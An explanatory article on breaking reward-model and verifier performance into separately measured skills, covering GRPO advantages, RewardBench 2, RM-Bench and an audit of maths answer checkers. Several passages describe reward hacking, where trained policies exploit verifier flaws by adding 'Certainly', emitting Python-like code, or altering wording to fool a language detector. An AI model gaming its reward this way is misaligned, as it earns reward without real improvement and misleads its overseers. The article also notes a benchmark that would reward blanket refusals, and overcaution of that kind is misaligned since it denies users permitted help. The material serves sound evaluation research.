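# Breaking down reward model and verifier performance into separately measured skills

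## Reward models, verifiers and what a single score hides

To tell good outputs from bad ones without a person reading every output, developers of language models mostly use two kinds of program. A reward model is a model trained, usually on human or model preferences, to give an output a score. A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an output meets a criterion such as correctness. The model whose outputs they evaluate, often during its training, is called the policy. Researchers tend to report one accuracy figure for a reward model or verifier, but two verifiers with quite different faults can have the same accuracy.

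Suppose two verifiers grade the same 100 answers to maths questions, 50 right and 50 wrong. Verifier A fails to extract the result from 20 of them, perhaps because it looks for a boxed result and these answers give theirs in a sentence. It judges the other 80 correctly. Verifier B extracts all 100 results and accepts every right answer, but it also accepts 20 wrong ones. If failed extractions count as errors, both verifiers are 80% accurate. A needs a better parser, the part of the program that extracts the result, and more mathematical skill would not fix its errors. B's parser already works, so it needs better judgement.

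The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that a verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. B's false-positive rate is 40% (20 out of 50), and its false-negative rate is zero. A's rates depend on how the surrounding code handles a missing verdict. If the code treats it as a rejection, A's false-negative rate is 40% when all 20 unread answers are right. When ten are right and ten are wrong, the rate is 20% and A's accuracy rises to 90%, because the ten wrong answers are correctly rejected by accident.

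Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, warns that a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer would show a false-positive rate of zero. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that yield any verdict, separately from accuracy on those inputs. In one test, Xin gave several maths verifiers correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. A verifier built on the algebra library SymPy judged 87.3% of them, all correctly, and lost the other 12.7% because it failed to process them. Another verifier, which tidies up text strings and compares them, returned a verdict on every input but wrongly rejected 4.8%. Because every input was a correct answer, the test did not measure false positives.

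### Where the scores come from and where they go

A reward model gets its scale from comparisons. In the standard set-up, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*, each training item is a prompt with two outputs, one of which a person or an automatic measure has ranked higher. The model learns scores $r$ so that the probability of the first output winning is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}.$$

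A reward model's score means little by itself, because only the difference between two scores determines which output the model predicts people will prefer, and how strongly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, scores of 2 and 1 give the first output a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that no unique reward function fits such preference data unless someone fixes the score of a reference output.

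Verifiers are meant to give an absolute verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes programs that compare a final answer with a reference, programs that run the output (such as code against tests), and language models that read the output and judge it. The distinction between verifiers and reward models is not sharp. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses the two terms interchangeably for a model that reads a coding agent's work and returns a number between 0 and 1.

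The scores have three uses. In benchmark scoring, a verifier turns free-text answers into the accuracy figures that laboratories publish, and its errors make those figures wrong but don't change the model. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N outputs and the one with the highest score is kept. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a verifier for this use on school maths. They labelled sample solutions by final answer alone, so flawed reasoning that reached the right number counted as correct, and at test time they kept the top-ranked of 100 solutions. Only the top of the ranking matters in selection, so a verifier that scored everything 0.3 too low would pick the same solution. With their smaller model, results improved up to about 400 candidates and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the search finding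 solutions that fool the verifier.

Training, the third use, makes the heaviest demands, because there the scores change the policy.

### A group of four rewards

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy produces a group of outputs for one prompt, a reward model or verifier scores each, and every output receives an advantage:

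$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has two right outputs followed by two wrong ones, and the verifier judges all four correctly. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (Some code divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, which gives advantages of ±0.87; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.) The faults of A and B change these numbers as follows.

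| What happens | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts correct | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| A cannot read the second output, which gets 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| B accepts the third output | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Every output gets the same verdict | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

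A's fault pushes the policy away from a right answer, and B's pushes it towards a wrong one. In the bottom row, the scores are all the same, so the policy learns nothing from the group, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Signal collapse, in which a verifier gives nearly every output the same verdict, fills training with such groups.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantages on questions where nearly all the outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. *DeepSeekMath*'s training run used groups of 64 outputs. If all 64 outputs for a hard question are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that output's advantage is $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.9. A rare false positive can therefore have a large effect on training for questions where the policy has no right answers to learn from.

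The harm an error does depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in an otherwise exact verifier and trained small models on sums of decimals. When the verifier rejected right answers that used a common formula notation, the policy first dropped the notation and then reached about the same final level as without the fault. This resembles A. False positives did more harm. When the verifier accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving too early. When the trigger was "python", it wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi give the final success rates from this work as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with no fault.

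A summary figure that combines both error rates would miss this. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use one such figure in *Rate or Fate?*, Youden's index, $J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$. If A's 20 unread answers were all correct and count as rejections, A and B both have $J = 0.6$. The paper finds that random errors mainly slow learning as long as $J$ stays above zero. Random errors occur at a fixed rate whatever the policy writes, but the errors of real verifiers usually follow a pattern, which a policy can learn.

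The evidence for the contrast between A and B comes largely from planted faults, one arithmetic task and models of at most 7 billion parameters. A's fault, false negatives, looks like the milder one, but it can still hurt training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the trained policy scored 51.8 with a rule-based verifier's naturally occurring false negatives and 54.5 after repair.

### Form, grounding, discrimination and calibration

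Besides a 1 or a 0, many verifiers give reasons or a score that can be read as a probability. Each of these outputs can be good or bad independently of the others. A component is one separately measured part of a verifier's performance.

Format compliance means that an output has the required form, so that a program can read a verdict or an answer from it. Grounding means that the reasons or evidence given for a verdict exist in the material being judged and support the verdict. Discrimination is how well scores separate good outputs from bad ones, regardless of the scores' absolute level. Calibration is how closely scores match the observed frequency of correct outputs. For example, about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 should be correct.

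Suppose a verifier has to fill in a form for each of the same 100 answers, giving a score from 0 to 1 and quoting a line from the answer as its reason.

- Format compliance alone: the verifier fills in every form faultlessly, gives each answer 0.9, and quotes lines that appear in none of them.
- Grounding alone: the verifier ignores the form and writes a loose paragraph. It cites a real and sound step, calls the answer right and puts its confidence at 0.9. The wrong answers contain sound steps too, so all 100 get the same treatment. The evidence exists and counts in favour of the verdict, though it is thin.
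- Discrimination alone: the verifier buries its score in prose and invents its quotations, but a patient reader who digs out the numbers finds 0.2 for every right answer and 0.1 for every wrong one.
- Calibration alone: the verifier writes "fifty-fifty" under each answer, in words where the form requires a number, with an invented reason. Half the answers are right, so the estimate is perfectly calibrated and no help at all in choosing between them.

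Medical statisticians have long been concerned with the gap between discrimination and calibration. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that predicts risks of 7% and 1% for two patients whose observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly but underestimates both risks tenfold. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) discuss a comparison that shows the practical effect of poor calibration. Two models of heart-disease risk, tested on 2 million British patients, had almost equal discrimination (0.771 and 0.776, where 1 is perfect). At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, the well-calibrated model would have selected 110 men in every 1,000, while the other, which overestimated risk, would have selected 206.

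This kind of calibration error often does no harm in best-of-N selection, because it doesn't change how the candidates are ranked. It matters when someone sets a threshold on the score or uses the score as the size of a reward.

### The verifier's skill and the policy's skill

A verifier's accuracy depends partly on how often the policy it evaluates is right. B accepts all right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its accuracy is 80% with a policy that is right half the time, 96% with one that is right 90% of the time, and 64% with one that is right 10% of the time. The "fifty-fifty" verifier likewise loses its calibration as soon as the policy improves. Van Calster and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, in which a model from a setting where a disease is common tends to overstate risk where the disease is rarer.

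The reverse confusion is more dangerous because it can make a policy look better than it is. When B supplies the reward, a policy that is right half the time earns an average of 0.70, made up of 0.50 from right answers and 0.20 from wrong ones that B accepts. If the average then rises to 0.80, the policy may now be right two-thirds of the time. Or it may still be right half the time, with B now accepting 60% of its wrong answers because training has favoured the kind B accepts. The reward curve is the same in both cases. Egashira and colleagues saw a strong form of the second effect with a verifier that accepted near misses. Its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, after which nearly every output earned full reward and progress stalled.

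Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in how it is measured, without the improvement it was meant to track. It does not require intent, since updates like those in the table are enough to cause it. To detect it, researchers compare the proxy reward, the score used in training, with a reference reward, a score from stronger or independent judges used only as a check. They also have to measure the verifier on outputs from the policy currently in training (on-policy outputs), because error rates from a fixed test set may no longer apply.

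Formatting failures are similarly hard to attribute. When verifier A can't parse an answer, it gives no verdict, whether the policy ignored a formatting instruction or A's parser accepts too few formats.

### Three ways to split performance

A researcher can split performance by test item, using a separate set of prompts for each skill. *RewardBench 2* does this with six sets, including maths, factuality and safety. A low maths score suggests that the reward model is weak at maths, but doesn't show whether it misread the answers, misjudged them or was influenced by their style.

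A verifier's output can be split into form, verdict, reasons and confidence, each measured separately on the same items. This would immediately distinguish A from B. Work on maths answer verifiers separates misread answers from wrong judgements, and work on claim and proof verifiers separates verdicts from the reasons behind them. *SWE-RM* evaluates the score itself separately for ranking, discrimination and calibration, and the main problem in the case of a medical claim verifier is a loss of discrimination during training. Training runs on logic puzzles and instruction following split the policy's outputs in a similar way, since a gain in form there can be mistaken for a gain in substance.

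The remaining way to split a score is by source of error: the verifier, the criteria it applies, or the policy. Research on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a verifier scores one at a time, depends on this split. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) have a training verifier and a stronger panel apply the same rubric to the same outputs, so a gap between their scores suggests an error by the training verifier. They then compare verdicts made with and without the rubric to find what it leaves out. *Reward Auditor* also addresses attribution, since it examines whether a change in performance comes from one component. Splitting by source is usually the most expensive of the three because it needs a second, better judgment of the same outputs, which can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel a stronger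 reference rather than ground truth.

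## RewardBench 2: separate test sets for separate skills

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) already used separate test sets for separate skills in the first RewardBench, which came out in March 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement describes four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each item had a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and a reward model was correct on an item if it scored the chosen answer higher. Many of the prompts came from existing evaluations, and the leading models soon scored very well.

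Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and leading models score 20 or more points lower on it. About 70% of the prompts in its 1,865 items are previously unpublished messages that people sent to chatbots, and the team checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. Except in the Ties subset, each item has one chosen and three rejected answers, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

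- Factuality (475 items) tests whether a reward model notices false statements. One prompt asks for the differences between Test and one-day cricket, and a rejected answer invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. Some errors are natural, while others come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. GPT-4o labelled the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of each four, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which they disagreed.
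- Precise Instruction Following (160) adds a constraint that a program can check, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. Only one of the four answers obeys it. All four come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar.
- Math (183) ranges from school geometry to college calculus. In one item, the rejected answers call a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° obtuse. The team took the majority answer from a pool of models as correct, had a small language model grade each answer against it, and then checked every item by hand.
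- Safety (450) tests whether a reward model favours declining a harmful request. One prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen answer declines and the three rejected ones comply. GPT-4o judged compliance using written rubrics, and the team checked every item.
- Focus (495) tests whether a reward model prefers an answer to the question asked. A language model alters the prompt slightly, and answers to the altered versions become the rejected answers. For a prompt about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one rejected answer discusses the environmental effects. The labels follow from this method, and the team checked the method instead of every item.
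- Ties (102) has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The team wrote these items with help from AI models.

Ties needs its own scoring rule because picking one best answer would make no sense. A reward model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one. It earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If $c$ stands for the scores of right answers and $w$ for those of wrong ones, the natural reading of the two conditions is

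$$\min c > \max w \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min c - \max w > \max c - \min c.$$

Suppose "red" scores 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "brown" 3.0. The gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so both conditions hold. If the scores are instead 9, 4 and 3, the two right answers still score highest, but the spread is 5 and the gap is only 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 5 means a 99% preference for "red" over "green", and a policy trained on such scores would learn to answer "red" every time.

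The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so one Ties item counts almost five times as much as one Focus item. Published averages are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, and *VERA* (2026) has its judges only select an answer in Ties, which ignores the margins.

### Similar averages, different profiles

Malik and colleagues tested both reward models and general language models acting as judges. These two pairs have almost the same averages:

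| Subset | PGRM (Databricks) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 79.4 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 50.6 | 61.9 | 54.4 | 37.5 |
| Math | 74.0 | 89.8 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Safety | 92.9 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 96.9 |
| Focus | 94.2 | 80.5 | 92.1 | 91.7 |
| Ties | 88.9 | 81.1 | 67.2 | 81.8 |
| Average | 80.0 | 79.5 | 75.4 | 75.3 |

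Gemini is clearly the better choice for verifying maths, and PGRM is the better choice for someone worried about off-topic answers. Math and Precise Instruction Following each have fewer than 200 items, so the sampling error for a model scoring between 50% and 75% is about six to eight points either way. Gemini's 16-point lead in Math is well beyond that. Its 11-point lead in following precise instructions is less secure, and PGRM's four-point lead in Factuality could easily be chance.

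The test procedure affects some of these scores too. General language models rated answers from 1 to 10 and often gave several answers the same rating, which may have lowered Claude's score in Ties. Malik and colleagues also note that providers' content filters may have interfered with some Safety requests.

Subset scores are perhaps most useful for following one model through training. *VERA* reports that its method improved judges of two sizes on all five subsets other than Safety, compared with two alternative training methods. Safety accuracy, however, fell during the final stage of training, from 81.4% to 50.4% for the smaller judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for the larger. The training had no dedicated safety objective. In an average across subsets, the gains elsewhere would have offset much of this loss.

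The best published averages have risen only slightly since the benchmark appeared. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the original table with 84.1. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 85.0 for a judge that consults checklists and runs tools, and 86.0 when the judge also received material specific to each item. These appear to be the highest published scores as of late 2026, but papers such as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still use the benchmark, so a higher score may exist.

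### Style and substance in RM-Bench

Separate subsets can't reveal a fault that affects scores on all of them, such as a preference for long, neatly formatted answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures that preference directly. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, code, maths and safety, and each has a right and a wrong answer. Each answer comes in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

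Comparing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, easy accuracy the three in which the right version has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy the three in which the wrong version does. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66.

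| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

A model that ignored style would score the same in the first three columns. One that judged only by style and preferred elaborate answers would score 100% in the easy column and 0% in the hard one. Skywork picks the right answer in three-quarters of the matched pairs, but it often chooses the wrong answer when that answer has the more elaborate style. Its accuracy on the hard pairs is 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and falls to 28.4% for maths and 30.7% for code. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does worst when the right answer is the elaborate one.

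These results date from 2024, and the best models have since improved a great deal. Chen and colleagues list a score of 92.8 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. If that is the usual average of the three accuracies, its hard accuracy must be at least 78%, even if the other two are perfect.

### Predicting the results of selection and training

Training a policy with every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to choose one by its benchmark accuracy. This works fairly well for best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had a small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answers. The average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). The Factuality subset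 was the best single predictor, and the Math subset predicted results in maths and coding particularly well. However, the set-up favoured a high correlation because the team deliberately used a weak generator. Stronger ones gave so many right answers that the choice among them mattered little.

Training gave a very different result. The team trained the same small model with 17 reward models, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

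| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but trained on deliberately reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Trained only on preference data with other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

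The benchmark identifies terrible reward models, but among matched reward models scoring above about 50, a higher score makes little difference to the final result. Mismatched reward models do badly despite their scores. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at best-of-N selection, yet it raised the policy by only 0.4 points. Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and final result is about 0.72, calculated from the published figures. It falls to about 0.21 without the single worst reward model and is slightly negative among the nine matched, normally trained ones.

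Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of using the finished reward model. They saw the same pattern with RM-Bench and the 2024 RewardBench. This advice is based on five mismatched runs and one policy, and the experiments don't establish why the mismatch does so much harm.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which measurements of a reward model best predict what people think of the policy trained with it. They used nine reward models to choose training examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired its top answer with a lower-ranked one. They then trained Llama on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which doesn't require scoring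 new outputs during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for blind comparisons of language models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

The best predictor of the final ranking, and one of the simplest, was how accurately a reward model picked the answer people preferred from each pair, which had a correlation of 0.77. Measures of whether a reward model puts 20 language models in the right order had almost no correlation with the final ranking. A reward model can get that order right on average while misjudging many individual pairs, and training depends on individual pairs. Scores on the 2024 RewardBench correlated negatively with the results for these top models.

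Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with correlations of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. This is a good reason to look at the lowest subset scores, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only nine reward models. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared a dozen metrics across a dozen domains, so some were likely to correlate well by chance.

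RM-Bench's evidence on this point is weaker still. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models and the policies trained with them. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results in maths, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 RewardBench. The p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, which may have raised the correlation.

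### What else differs between the answers

A subset score measures a single skill only if the right and wrong answers differ in no other way that a reward model could use to tell them apart. None of the subsets fully meets this condition, and Safety in RewardBench 2 is perhaps the clearest case. The chosen answer always declines and the rejected ones always comply, so a reward model that favoured refusing every request, even innocent ones, would get full marks. The drop in *VERA* could therefore reflect a loss of judgement about harm or just a weaker preference for refusals. RM-Bench can separate these explanations because, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), 284 of its safety prompts are harmful and call for a refusal, while 157 only sound alarming (such as how to kill an enemy in a video game) and call for a helpful answer.

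A reward model's ranking can also depend on which model wrote the answers. When Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, those built on each model family slightly favoured that family's answers. The researchers therefore drew the answers in most subsets from a wide pool of models. Precise Instruction Following controls for this most strictly, because all four answers come from one model. RM-Bench mostly uses GPT-4o for both the better and the worse answer, but its harmful answers come from an uncensored Llama model and its refusals from GPT-4o, so a reward model could score well on that part by recognising which model wrote each answer.

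Errors produced on instruction can also be easier to detect than natural ones. In Factuality, Malik and colleagues found that reward models had the most difficulty when all the rejected answers contained natural mistakes. They still included items with instructed errors, which outnumber the natural ones, because natural mistakes alone would have produced too few items. A high Factuality score may therefore overstate how well a reward model catches the errors a policy makes by itself.

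Length is harder to control because it can be a real clue to correctness. Frick and colleagues tested a naive baseline that favours verbose answers, and it chose the correct answer in only 31% of their coding pairs. Choosing the shorter program would therefore be right about 69% of the time, more often than all but one of the 15 reward models and judges they compared. The language models had written these answers without being told to make mistakes. RM-Bench has some of this problem even within a single style. Its detailed plain-text chat answers average 351 tokens (word fragments) when right and 406 when wrong, so a preference for longer answers lowers normal accuracy too. A simple check for this is a baseline that uses only length, which *Patterning in Practice* includes for RM-Bench. Changing one feature of an answer at a time is a more direct test, and *Reward Auditor* adds significance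 levels to it.

The source of the prompts can favour some reward models over others. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench agree less closely for outside developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves. They suspect that the outside developers had tuned their models to the first version. Training data also has a large effect on particular subsets. With the same base model, switching from one preference collection (Tulu) to another (Skywork) raised Focus from 71.3 to 93.7 and lowered Factuality from 74.3 to 62.9. The Focus score can't show whether the model became better at judging relevance or the new data contained answers that resemble the rejected ones in Focus.

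One way to find out is to test the same skill with different items. Among the leading models in Malik and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores highest on precise instructions, at 66.3%. On IF-RewardBench, which also tests how well models judge whether answers follow instructions, Chen and colleagues report an average Kendall correlation of 0.133 for it, where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference ranking and 0 is none. Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model without special training as a judge, reaches 0.411. IF-RewardBench includes longer conversations and system prompts (standing instructions from a developer), but even on its single-turn part the Skywork model scores only 0.153.

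## Maths answer checkers: misread answers and wrong judgements

RewardBench 2 depends on labels, which can be wrong. Maths answers allow a stricter test. Adding a full stop to "1/2" doesn't change its value, so a verifier that rejects the new version has made an error, whatever a labeller might think. Xin's September 2026 audit applies this idea to four open maths verifiers.

### How the audit works

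Each test starts from a reference answer, the stored solution to a maths problem. A program rewrites the answer in one of 43 ways, which fall into 14 categories such as whitespace and punctuation, fractions, square roots and sets. Some rewrites keep the value, so a rejection is a false negative. Others change it, such as by adding 1, so an acceptance is a false positive. The verifier compares the rewritten answer with the original, and Xin records whether it accepts, rejects, crashes or runs out of time. A mistake in the reference answer doesn't affect the test, which depends only on whether the two expressions are equal.

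Xin used 4,990 reference answers. Most came from public collections of maths problems, but Xin generated 2,000 of them because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from these verifiers:

- Math-Verify, an open library from Hugging Face, in its default setting for LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting formulas.
- Math-Verify set to read plain expressions instead.
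- A string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math line of code, which tidies both answers and compares the text.
- A cascade that compares the text, then the numerical values with a tolerance of 0.01%, and finally the algebra, using the SymPy library.

Some verifiers expect other code to extract the answer first, so counting their failures on whole sentences as errors would be unfair. Xin therefore listed the answer forms each verifier is meant to handle and counted errors only on those. The lists involve some judgement, and Xin published them so that others can dispute them.

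### Similar totals, opposite causes

These are the results for rewrites that keep the value, where a perfect verifier would accept everything:

| Verifier | Rewrites in scope | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

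The spread is 41 points, but the rows don't cover quite the same rewrites. If every verifier were tested on all 31,266, acceptance would range from about 42% to 87% (calculated from the published category rates). Xin reports a range of 57.5% to 88.3% without the synthetic answers, so the spread depends on the test set but is large in every version.

The string normaliser looks much better than the SymPy cascade in the table, mostly because its scope is narrower. It rejects all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 sets in the test, but its score there excludes both forms. Including them lowers its acceptance rate to about 87.0%, almost the same as the cascade's 87.3%.

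The two verifiers fail on nearly the same answers. Where both gave a verdict, they disagreed on only 0.4% of rewrites, so almost all of the normaliser's roughly 4,100 rejections must be among the 3,967 rewrites that the cascade couldn't process. In the whitespace category, each fails 694 times. The normaliser reads these answers but wrongly judges them to be different from the reference, so it needs better equivalence rules. The cascade's parser raises an error before any judgement is made, so it needs to handle more notation. If a missing verdict earns zero reward, a developer can distinguish these faults only by looking at the coverage figure.

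Whitespace and punctuation cause 93.0% of the default Math-Verify setting's failures and 74.1% of the plain-expression setting's. Both settings accept one half written as a LaTeX fraction but reject it when a full stop or line break is added at the end. This helps developers, because stripping a full stop is much easier than writing a better formula parser. But the 93.0% figure is partly due to the make-up of the test, since half of all the rewrites are whitespace rewrites. The default setting is about equally bad at whitespace rewrites and sets, rejecting 37.2% and 37.5% of them respectively. Which of the two causes more errors in practice depends on how often a policy writes each form, which Xin doesn't estimate.

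The most striking false positives come from the SymPy cascade, which accepts every rewrite that is off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, and rejects every one when it is below 10,000. This happens because the cascade has a tolerance of 0.01%, which allows an error of 1 at 10,000 and an error of 100 at a million. That tolerance makes sense for a measured length but not for a count. The cascade's average false-positive rate on this test is 16.0% because 206 of the 1,287 reference answers were 10,000 or more. The other three verifiers rejected every off-by-one answer.

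Verifiers accepted between 0% (the string normaliser) and 75.1% (Math-Verify's default setting) of correct answers written inside a box, a common format for final answers. These differences also affect published benchmark results. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can move scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. They recommend that researchers report the verifier's version, extraction settings and coverage, and measure its error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

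Xin tested only open implementations, so the figures may not hold for large laboratories' private verifiers. The audit also involved no training runs, so the effect of these errors on a policy has to be estimated from theory and other experiments.

### From error rates to training signal

Let $a$ be the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers and $b$ the rate at which it rejects right ones. If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0, a right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The expected gap between them is

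$$E[r \mid \text{right}] - E[r \mid \text{wrong}] = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b,$$

which is Youden's index. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.30$, right answers earn 0.70 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so the gap is 0.65 instead of 1. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the part that right and wrong answers share, and the remaining signal has 65% of its full strength.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the result. For large groups, the gap in advantages between right and wrong answers is 61% of what it would be without checker errors when the policy is right 10% of the time, 67% when it is right half the time, and 40% when it is right 90% of the time. Frequent rejections of right answers shrink the gap most when the policy is already good. Swapping the two error rates also swaps the 61% and the 40%, so frequent false positives shrink the gap most when the policy is weak.

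Gupta and Joshi summarise a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues that fits this pattern. Two verifiers had an index of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 with the one that made mostly false negatives and 14.6 with the one that made mostly false positives. It scored 20.8 with a verifier that made no errors, which suggests the policy failed most of the tasks.

### Errors concentrated in one category

The derivation assumes that every right answer runs the same 30% risk of rejection. Suppose instead that 30% of the training questions have sets as answers, and that the verifier rejects every right answer to those questions but none to the others. It still accepts 5% of wrong answers everywhere, and the policy is equally good at both kinds of question. On the ordinary questions, the gap is now 0.95. On the questions about sets it is −0.05, because right answers earn nothing while wrong ones occasionally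 earn 1. The average is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times (-0.05) = 0.65,$$

the same as before. But training now slightly favours wrong answers on almost a third of the questions. Random rejections average out over many outputs, while these recur every time the question comes up.

Some evidence suggests that real errors cluster by question. In another study by Xin, which Gupta and Joshi cite, verifier failures on eight outputs for the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean that the failures were unrelated. Question difficulty may explain part of this clustering.

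At least for false negatives, verifier errors that depend on an answer's wording are less of a problem than errors that depend on the question. A policy can't avoid questions about sets, but it can learn to leave out a full stop, which raises its reward without improving its maths. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every right answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at the arithmetic, although later than usual.

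False positives reward the policy for producing the pattern that triggers them. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-word phrases as triggers and found that the outcome depended mostly on how often the untrained policy wrote the phrase and whether outputs containing it tended to be right. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if the phrase went with wrong answers, and usually to a plateau if it went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers tended to disappear during training.

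Egashira and colleagues also showed directly that a verifier with a lower error rate can do more harm. They compared one verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the policy trained with it ended up worse, probably because training pushed its answers consistently too high or too low. Xin's SymPy cascade has a similar tolerance, but the same damage can't be assumed there, because Egashira and colleagues set theirs at 10% or 100%, at least a thousand times looser, which let a policy earn reward for much cruder guesses.

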